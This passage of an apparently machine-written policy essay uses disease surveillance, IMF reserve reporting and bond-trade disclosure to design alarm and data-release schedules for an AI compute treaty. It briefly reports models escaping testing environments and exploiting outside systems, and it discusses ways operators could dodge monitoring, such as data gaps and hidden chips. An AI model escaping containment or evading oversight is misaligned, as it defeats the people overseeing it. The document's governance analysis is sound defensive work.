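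Monthly reports can be too slow. In Lebanon, where doctors had to report certain diseases only once a month, the first alert came four to five weeks after the first cases, according to *Electronic surveillance of outbreaks in Lebanon*. The monthly schedule contributed to the delay, but some districts also failed to pass on their data every week, and ministry staff entered it late during holidays.

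Data can also arrive too early to be reliable. *Surveillance of severe acute respiratory infections using ICD-10 diagnosis codes* compared early and later versions of Danish hospital figures. One day after the end of a week, the records contained only 41 to 62 per cent of the admissions that eventually appeared, and they did not show a rise in early winter. After eight days they were 87 to 93 per cent complete and showed the same pattern as the final data. If data centres reported at different speeds, a secretariat might lose little by waiting a week, because the first figures would be misleading.

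Irregular delays are especially harmful. *Long time frames to detect the impact of changing COVID-19 measures* estimated how long officials in British Columbia would need to measure the effect of social distancing from daily case counts. They would need 31 days if cases took an average of 8.8 days to reach the statistics, 20 days if they took 4.4, and 14 days if they took about one. Cutting the average delay by about eight days therefore shortened the time needed by 17 days.

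Part of the reason is that the longer delays also varied more from patient to patient, so a sudden change in infections was spread over many days of reports. If every case had been reported exactly 8.8 days late, the wait would probably have been about 22 days, because the whole curve would have shifted without changing shape. A fixed embargo on AI data would likewise be a less harmful kind of delay than the irregular one caused by operators reporting on no set schedule.

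### How late is too late for an outbreak

Bonačić Marinović, Swaan and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Reporting Timeliness to Improve Outbreak Control*, calculated how quickly Dutch doctors and laboratories would have to report six diseases for health workers to stop an outbreak. When a report arrives, health workers isolate the patient and trace the people the patient has infected. This stops the outbreak only if those people have not already infected too many others. The table gives median times, and its last column uses the stricter of the study's two tests for whether an outbreak is under control.

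| Disease | From one patient's symptoms to those of the next | From symptoms to report | Longest delay that allows control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis A | 27.5 days | 8.6 days | 8 days |
| Mumps | 19.1 days | 9.0 days | 3 days |
| Measles | 11.6 days | 9.0 days | 2 days |
| Shigellosis | 5 days | 14.6 days | 1 day |
| Hepatitis B | 47.5 days | 14.7 days | 1 day |
| Whooping cough | 16 days | 40.8 days | None is short enough |

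A nine-day delay is therefore nearly acceptable for hepatitis A and far too long for measles. Hepatitis B spreads slowly but still needs a report within a day, because its carriers often infect others before they have symptoms. Much of the available time has passed before anyone could report the case. A training run that looks like ordinary work for its first month would pose the same problem.

The calculation assumes that health workers trace and isolate everyone at once, so the real time limits are shorter. In the same calculation, faster reporting could not bring any of the six diseases under control if more than about 30 per cent of cases went unreported. An AI treaty might tolerate more gaps, since an unreported data centre doing lawful work does not spread harm as an unreported case can, but it would still fail if the missing site was the one that broke the rules.

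*Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, a 2025 modelling study, compared strategies for imposing and lifting restrictions during an epidemic. All of them worked better with incomplete case counts than with late ones. That seems to favour coarse, prompt data over exact, late data. But a health agency that sees half the cases can still follow the epidemic if the missing half resembles the rest. In AI monitoring, the missing data would differ from the rest, because a government would choose what to leave out and would omit any violation.

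The main limit on applying findings from disease surveillance to AI monitoring is that a government that knew the district boundaries could place its chips to avoid detection, whereas patients do not position themselves to avoid it. The methods also estimate what is normal from hundreds or thousands of cases, but many countries have only a handful of large AI sites, and one new building can double the total. The simulated detection rates are therefore best read as evidence that merging can substantially reduce detection, not as estimates for AI.

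### Mexico's late reserves

Governments sometimes hide weaknesses in their finances. A central bank keeps reserves of foreign money, mostly dollars, and uses them to buy its own currency when investors are selling it. If investors think the reserves are running out, they rush to sell before the currency loses value. Low reserves are therefore a warning sign that a government in trouble would rather not reveal.

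In 1994 Mexico was using its foreign reserves to support the peso. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors member countries' finances and lends to those in difficulty, received Mexico's reserves figures two to three months late, and some figures on money and public debt even later. Reichmann (2016), in *Progress Through Crises*, a study for the IMF's evaluation office, reports that the delay kept the IMF from seeing the danger early. According to the IMF's official history, its deputy head, Stanley Fischer, learned that Mexico planned to devalue the peso only on the night of 19 December, when a US Treasury official mentioned it during a phone call about the Middle East.

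Mexico then devalued the peso and let it float, and within months the peso had lost more than half its value. The central bank did not have enough dollars for everyone who wanted to exchange pesos. The United States organised a rescue of up to $48.8 billion, according to a 1996 report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The crisis had built up through heavy short-term borrowing and weak banks rather than late data, but the late data removed the chance of a warning while the government could still have changed course.

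Some investors seem to have been better informed than others during the delay. Frankel and Schmukler, in *Country Fund Discounts and the Mexican Crisis of December 1994*, studied three investment funds whose shares traded in New York but whose holdings traded in Mexico. Just before the devaluation, the holdings fell in value faster than the shares, which suggests that Mexican investors lost confidence before foreign ones. This doesn't prove that the Mexican investors knew the reserves figures. An embargo on AI data could similarly leave governments that depend on the treaty's releases less informed than those with good intelligence services.

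### Thailand's incomplete reserves

Thailand's published reserve figures in 1997 did not show how much foreign currency its central bank had already promised to others. The bank was defending the baht with forward swaps, which committed it to hand over foreign currency at a later date. Buying baht outright would have reduced its reserves at once, but with swaps the published total stayed the same while the commitments grew. A central bank with $30 billion in reserves and $20 billion in such commitments would still publish a figure of $30 billion, though it had only $10 billion left to spend.

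Thailand did not publish these commitments or tell the IMF about them. Reichmann writes that IMF officials saw steady reserves and concluded that the crisis had passed. Publishing the same reserve total every day would not have helped, because it did not include the commitments.

A register of AI chips could have the same gap. A state might correctly declare every chip on its territory but rent 100,000 more in a country outside the treaty. Its published total would be exact and up to date, but of little use for judging how large a model it could train. Negotiators would have to decide whether the register covered only chips a state owned, or also those it used or had on order.

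### What the IMF then required

The IMF has no power to make governments publish data, so in 1996 it created a voluntary standard for countries that borrow on international markets. Countries that subscribe promise to publish a set of economic figures on a fixed schedule, and a public website lists what each country releases and when. The IMF does not certify that the figures are correct. If a country stops following the standard, the IMF can remove its entry from the site.

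After the Asian crisis, the IMF added a detailed form for reserves in 1999 to close the gap that Thailand had used.

| Data | How often | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves held | Monthly | One week |
| Full form, including short-term debts, forward deals and other possible claims on the reserves | Monthly | One month |
| Foreign debt, public and private | Quarterly | One quarter |

Under these rules, a reserves figure is at most about five and a half weeks old when the next one replaces it. The full form can be two months old when it is replaced, and the debt figures can be six months old.

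The schedule was a compromise, because some governments feared that weekly figures would fluctuate and unsettle the markets. They also wanted to conceal when they intervened and how much they held in each currency. The IMF therefore encouraged weekly publication of the full form but did not require it. Monthly totals show that a central bank has spent money, but not on which day.

Publication does not seem to have unsettled currencies. In *Exchange Rate Volatility and Reserves Transparency*, Cady and Gonzalez-Garcia (2007) compared 48 countries between 1991 and 2005. After adjusting for debt, inflation, growth and other influences, they found that a country's exchange rate against the dollar fluctuated about 20 per cent less once it began publishing the full form. They also list several studies in which emerging economies that subscribed to the IMF's standard paid less to borrow than those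 that did not.

The 20 per cent figure warrants some caution because both economists worked at the IMF, most of the countries began publishing within a few months of each other in 2000, and only eight countries that never published were available for comparison. Cady and Gonzalez-Garcia adjusted for influences that affected all countries in the same quarter, but a government's effort to put its finances in order might have both led it to adopt the form and steadied its currency.

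Better figures also did not prevent the next crisis. Reichmann notes that before 2007 there was plenty of data on rising debt and overheated markets, but the IMF ignored or misread much of it. An AI secretariat could fail in the same way if its staff expected large, friendly countries to behave.

Of the three fields, reserve reporting is the closest to AI monitoring in one respect, because the reporting party has a motive to deceive. But a country that publishes its reserves may get cheaper loans, because lenders want the information. States currently get no such reward for publishing their chip counts, so a treaty would have to provide one, such as easier access to imported chips.

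### Bond trades with the size cut off

In bond markets, regulators coarsened and delayed the data so that trading would continue. Since 2002, American dealers have had to report their corporate bond trades to TRACE, a system run by the industry regulator FINRA. FINRA publishes the price of each trade soon after receiving the report, but it caps the trade size it shows. A trade of more than $5 million in the bonds of a financially sound company appears only as "5MM+". For riskier companies, the cap is $1 million. FINRA publishes the exact sizes about six months later.

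The caps protect dealers who take on large blocks of bonds. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell $30 million of one company's bonds. A dealer buys them with its own money and spends the next few days looking for buyers. If other traders knew the size of the purchase, they would know the dealer had to sell and would offer less. The dealer would then pay the pension fund a lower price or turn it away. After six months the dealer has usually sold the bonds, so disclosing the size of the purchase no longer hurts it.

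Most investors gained from publication. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2006) found that trading costs fell by about half for bonds covered by the new system. They also fell by about 20 per cent for bonds outside it, perhaps because investors could use the published prices to value similar bonds. *Transparency and Liquidity* (Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri, 2007) compared medium-grade bonds whose trades FINRA's predecessor had started to publish against similar bonds whose trades stayed private. Costs fell for the first group except on very large trades, the kind that the caps were meant to protect.

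Dealers had warned that they would trade less, and trading did decline in the riskiest bonds. Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013), in *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, studied each group of bonds as it entered the system. In the last group, mostly bonds of risky companies, trading fell by 41 per cent and the spread of prices within a day fell by 25 per cent, even though the caps already applied. Some of the lost trades may have been dealers passing bonds among themselves, so the decline in trading does not show that investors could no longer sell.

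It is less clear whether more secrecy would have helped. In 2019 FINRA proposed an experiment with higher caps and a 48-hour delay for the largest trades. Critics objected that it would give the parties to those trades an advantage over everyone else, and FINRA never ran it. *Transparency and Liquidity: A Study of Block Trades* (Gemmill, 1996) compared periods when the London Stock Exchange published large share trades immediately, after 90 minutes and after a day, and found that delay did not make trading easier or cheaper.

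TRACE suggests that a treaty could blur only the most sensitive part of a record, for example by publishing a data centre's exact chip type but giving its chip count only up to a cap. But a cap, like an open top size band, hides the largest figures. This is harmless in a bond market, where a big trade breaks no rule, but the largest figures are the most important ones under a limit on computing. TRACE's cap also protects dealers partly because each published record omits their names and is one of thousands that day. A data centre above the cap would often be easy to identify.

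The gradual introduction of TRACE is easier to copy. Different bonds entered at different times, so researchers could check the dealers' predictions of harm against what happened. AI companies also predict harm from disclosure, and a treaty could test this by releasing figures for one class of sites a year before the others. The results would be less precise because there are so few AI companies, compared with thousands of bonds, and a company that wanted to keep its secrets would have a reason to exaggerate the damage.

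## Can a fast alarm go with slow, coarse publication?

Under TRACE, the regulator already sees exact trade sizes long before the public does. Similarly, an AI treaty's secretariat could analyse detailed data as they arrived, send member states a short alarm when the data met an agreed rule, and publish coarse figures later. The test-ban network also sends quick automatic lists before slower, reviewed bulletins, but its members get the raw recordings too.

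Only the alarm would then have to arrive in time to stop a training run. The table shows one possible schedule, with illustrative times.

| What is sent | Who receives it | When | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed data | Secretariat | Continuously | Readings and records from each site |
| Private question | Host government | Within a day of a positive test | Site, time and rule |
| Alarm | All member states | Within five days, unless the secretariat has ruled out a violation | Country, date, rule and degree of confidence |
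| Coarse figures | The public | A month after each quarter | Country totals and size bands |
| Full records | Investigators from member states | After five years, or sooner if someone lifts the embargo | Exact figures and a log of every positive test |

### AI laws that already work at two speeds

The EU's AI Act gives officials early notice of large models. Its current text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching a compute threshold, originally set at 10²⁵ FLOP, or within two weeks of learning that it will, whichever is earlier. Developers usually know beforehand because they allocate chips to large training runs in advance, according to a passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

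Without the earlier start, a developer with a large site could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in days and notify the Commission two weeks later. Crossing the threshold is lawful, so the notice does not signal a violation. The developer must send evidence that the model meets the threshold, and may argue that it poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, without trade secrets.

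The EU's voluntary code of practice also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. The Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

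California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) separates fast reporting from slow publication more clearly. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

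The summary will not reveal which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025), but readers may be able to guess. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known developers above the threshold, xAI and OpenAI. With only two, each could attribute any incident that wasn't its own to the other. More developers have probably crossed the threshold since then, but an unusual incident could still reveal which company was involved.

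SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so many near misses fall outside the law. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Fast reports also need prompt sorting to be of much use, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists sorting incident information among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

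| Arrangement | Fast report to officials | Slower release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, large models | Two weeks | Public list of models, kept up to date |
| EU code of practice, serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | – |
| SB 53, critical safety incidents | 24 hours or 15 days | Yearly anonymised summary |
| Paris Call | "Timely", with no deadline | Non-sensitive evaluation results, with no date |

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, comes closest of these arrangements to an international alarm. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies and said others could still join. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, including Japan and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported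 that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm. But they promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

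### What should trigger an alarm?

A treaty could rely on member states to raise the alarm by accusing one another, on the secretariat's staff, or on an automatic rule. Some arms control treaties let a member demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't use this right when a great power backs the violator. A small country that accused such a violator would risk retaliation. The researchers therefore favour automatic triggers, which would let unusual computing data start the process without any state making an accusation.

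They do not list the cases behind this claim, and states may have other reasons not to ask for an inspection, such as weak evidence or the wish to protect an intelligence source. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection of any country, with or without a patron. That makes it hard to show that patrons are the cause, but it supports the broader point that a treaty shouldn't depend on accusations.

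Automatic triggers are still subject to politics. A powerful state could push in negotiations for a trigger so high that it would rarely go off, and a government could still refuse to admit inspectors when it did. To keep governments from staying just below the trigger, the secretariat could keep the trigger's exact values secret, as statistics offices do with their suppression rules. It could deposit the values under seal and release them with the full records, so that states could later check whether it had treated everyone alike.

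An alarm could go off if a site with no approved training run shows the power-use pattern of training, or if a site's estimated chip count is too far above its declared count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would give notice before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check the notice before granting access. A large job without a notice could then also trigger an alarm.

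Missing data should trigger an alarm too, or an operator could avoid detection by unplugging the meter. The longest acceptable gap depends on the size of the site and the limit on training runs. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, seven hours would be enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The secretariat would have to add up short gaps, since a developer can pause a run and resume it in the next gap.

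### One false alarm a day

Suppose the secretariat monitors 1,000 sites and tests each one daily, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If all the sites are honest, it can expect one false alarm a day (1,000 × 0.001), or 365 a year. Each honest site has a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). A country with 400 of the sites would average one every two and a half days.

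Most alarms would be false even if someone was cheating. If one site carried out a forbidden run for 30 days of the year and the test detected it on 90 per cent of those days, 27 of about 390 alarms would be true, or about 7 per cent.

The secretariat could perhaps have enough staff to inspect after every alarm, even if one came every day. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year and that the OPCW has about 100 chemical weapons inspectors. If each visit took four inspectors a week, 365 visits a year would occupy about a third of a staff of 100. The political problem would be harder to manage, because governments that received a false alarm every day would soon ignore all alarms.

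Requiring several positive tests in a row would remove most false alarms. If a test catches a real run with probability q each day, k positives in a row take an average of

(1 − qᵏ) / (qᵏ(1 − q)) days.

The table applies this to the 1,000 sites, assuming that errors on different days are independent.

| Positive tests needed | False alarms | Average wait if q is 90% | Average wait if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
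| One | One a day | 1.1 days | 2 days |
| Two in a row | One every 2.7 years | 2.3 days | 6 days |
| Three in a row | One every 2,700 years | 3.7 days | 14 days |

Waiting for a second positive from a good test delays the alarm by little more than a day and nearly eliminates false alarms. If the test is poor, waiting for a third positive could take up most of a short training run.

The false-alarm figures are too optimistic if the cause of an error lasts into the next day. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.1 per cent, but a site with a false alarm today has a 50 per cent chance of another tomorrow. The secretariat would then see two in a row at an honest site about every four days, instead of every 2.7 years. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as the operator's job records, the electricity company's data or a visit.

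Such checks take longer. Suppose the secretariat repeats the test for one day, gives the host government two days to answer a question and then needs three days to get inspectors into the building. With power data analysed daily and 14 days for states to respond, the earlier calculation gave a worst case of 16 days from the start of a run to its end. Six days of confirmation raise that to 22, a day too late for a run as short as Microsoft's 21-day one. The schedule above therefore limits confirmation to five days. For a 100-day run, confirmation could take a month and still leave enough time to respond.

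The secretariat could send inspectors while it waits for the government's answer, which would cut confirmation to four days and the worst case to 20. The secretariat could also warn all member states after the second positive test so they could start conferring early, but they would then hear about some honest sites whose errors had lasted two days.

### What the alarm contains and who can lift the embargo

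An alarm can be short. SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally. A treaty alarm could give the country, the date, the rule at issue and the degree of confidence. Other governments can start asking questions without chip counts or power readings, and only the host and the inspectors need the site's address.

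An alarm's wording should not presume guilt. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. An alarm could likewise state that the data had met the rule for triggering it and leave open whether the country had broken the treaty.

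If the host's answer doesn't settle the matter, other states will want the detailed data before the embargo ends. California's SB 53 comes closest to a rule for this. The state's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't require them to pass reports on, and it provides no procedure for publishing them.

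A treaty would need a firmer rule, because each possible decision-maker has a weakness. A host government will agree to early release only if the data clear it. The head of the secretariat could act within hours but would face pressure from large members. A vote takes time, and if it had to be unanimous, a violator's patron could block the release.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Similarly, an embargo could end whenever an alarm was still unresolved after five days, unless three quarters of members voted to keep it. No single patron could then block the release. A faster route is needed when lives are in danger. The secretariat could go straight to an authority able to act, as under SB 53's 24-hour rule. This would avoid the kind of confusion that followed Fukushima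 over who could release the test-ban network's readings.

The date for opening the full records should depend on what they contain. SB 53 lets developers black out secrets in the safety documents they publish but makes them keep the originals for five years. By then, most chip counts and training dates would be harmless. The treaty might keep developers' training code and the addresses of hidden sites closed for longer and let investigators see them only under supervision.

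Opening the records would also let member states audit the secretariat. They could compare the log of positive tests with the alarms it sent, and ask about any positive test that didn't lead to an alarm.

### Leaks, trust and silence

If the rule concerns runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, even a short confirmed alarm lets every rival infer that someone in the named country has probably started one. If that country has only one large AI company, naming the country identifies the company. A lawful developer can avoid most of this exposure by declaring its run to the secretariat beforehand, since the run would then set off no alarm. If the secretariat told all members about every positive test, errors would still put roughly 300 of the 1,000 honest sites under suspicion each year. Checking positive tests privately first therefore protects secrets as well as the alarm's credibility.

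The objection that governments would have to trust an analysis they cannot check is harder to answer. They could inspect the analysis program and test it on invented data with known violations, but they would also need proof that the secretariat was running that program on genuine readings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests power meters that detect tampering, and neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also proposes a jointly verified data centre, where programs could process secret data without exposing it.

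None of this is ready yet. The board reports that expert views on building verification into AI hardware range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not currently verify an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, and answer "maybe" for five years from now, even with serious effort. They do think states could verify rules for computing in data centres within that time. Until verification is ready, a government with good intelligence could partly check an alarm, but most others would have to take it on trust.

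A secretariat might also hesitate to accuse a country that pays a large share of its budget. Automatic triggers help with the first step, but the staff must still decide whether the government's explanation is good enough. A deadline limits their discretion, because the alarm goes out without anyone's approval if they have not ruled out a violation within five days. They could still accept a weak excuse before the deadline, and only the later audit would expose that.

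The pay gap between inspectors and AI engineers could make the staff more cautious. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hopes to move to an AI company has a reason not to offend one. Higher salaries and a waiting period before such moves would weaken that incentive, though the waiting period would also make it harder to recruit inspectors.

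Governments may also treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing happened, much as readers could misunderstand the CTBTO's first statement about the alleged Chinese test. Suppose other states think there is a 10 per cent chance that a country is cheating, and the system catches 80 per cent of violations. After a year without an alarm, the chance falls to about 2 per cent:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.022.

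If half of all violations would take place at secret sites that the secretariat does not monitor, the system catches only 40 per cent of violations, and the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a violation only to about 6 per cent. That makes it much weaker evidence of compliance, and a government that doesn't know how many sites the system misses can't tell which case applies. The secretariat could therefore publish, with each quarterly release, the number of sites it monitored, the share of readings that never arrived, and the smallest training run it could reliably have detected.
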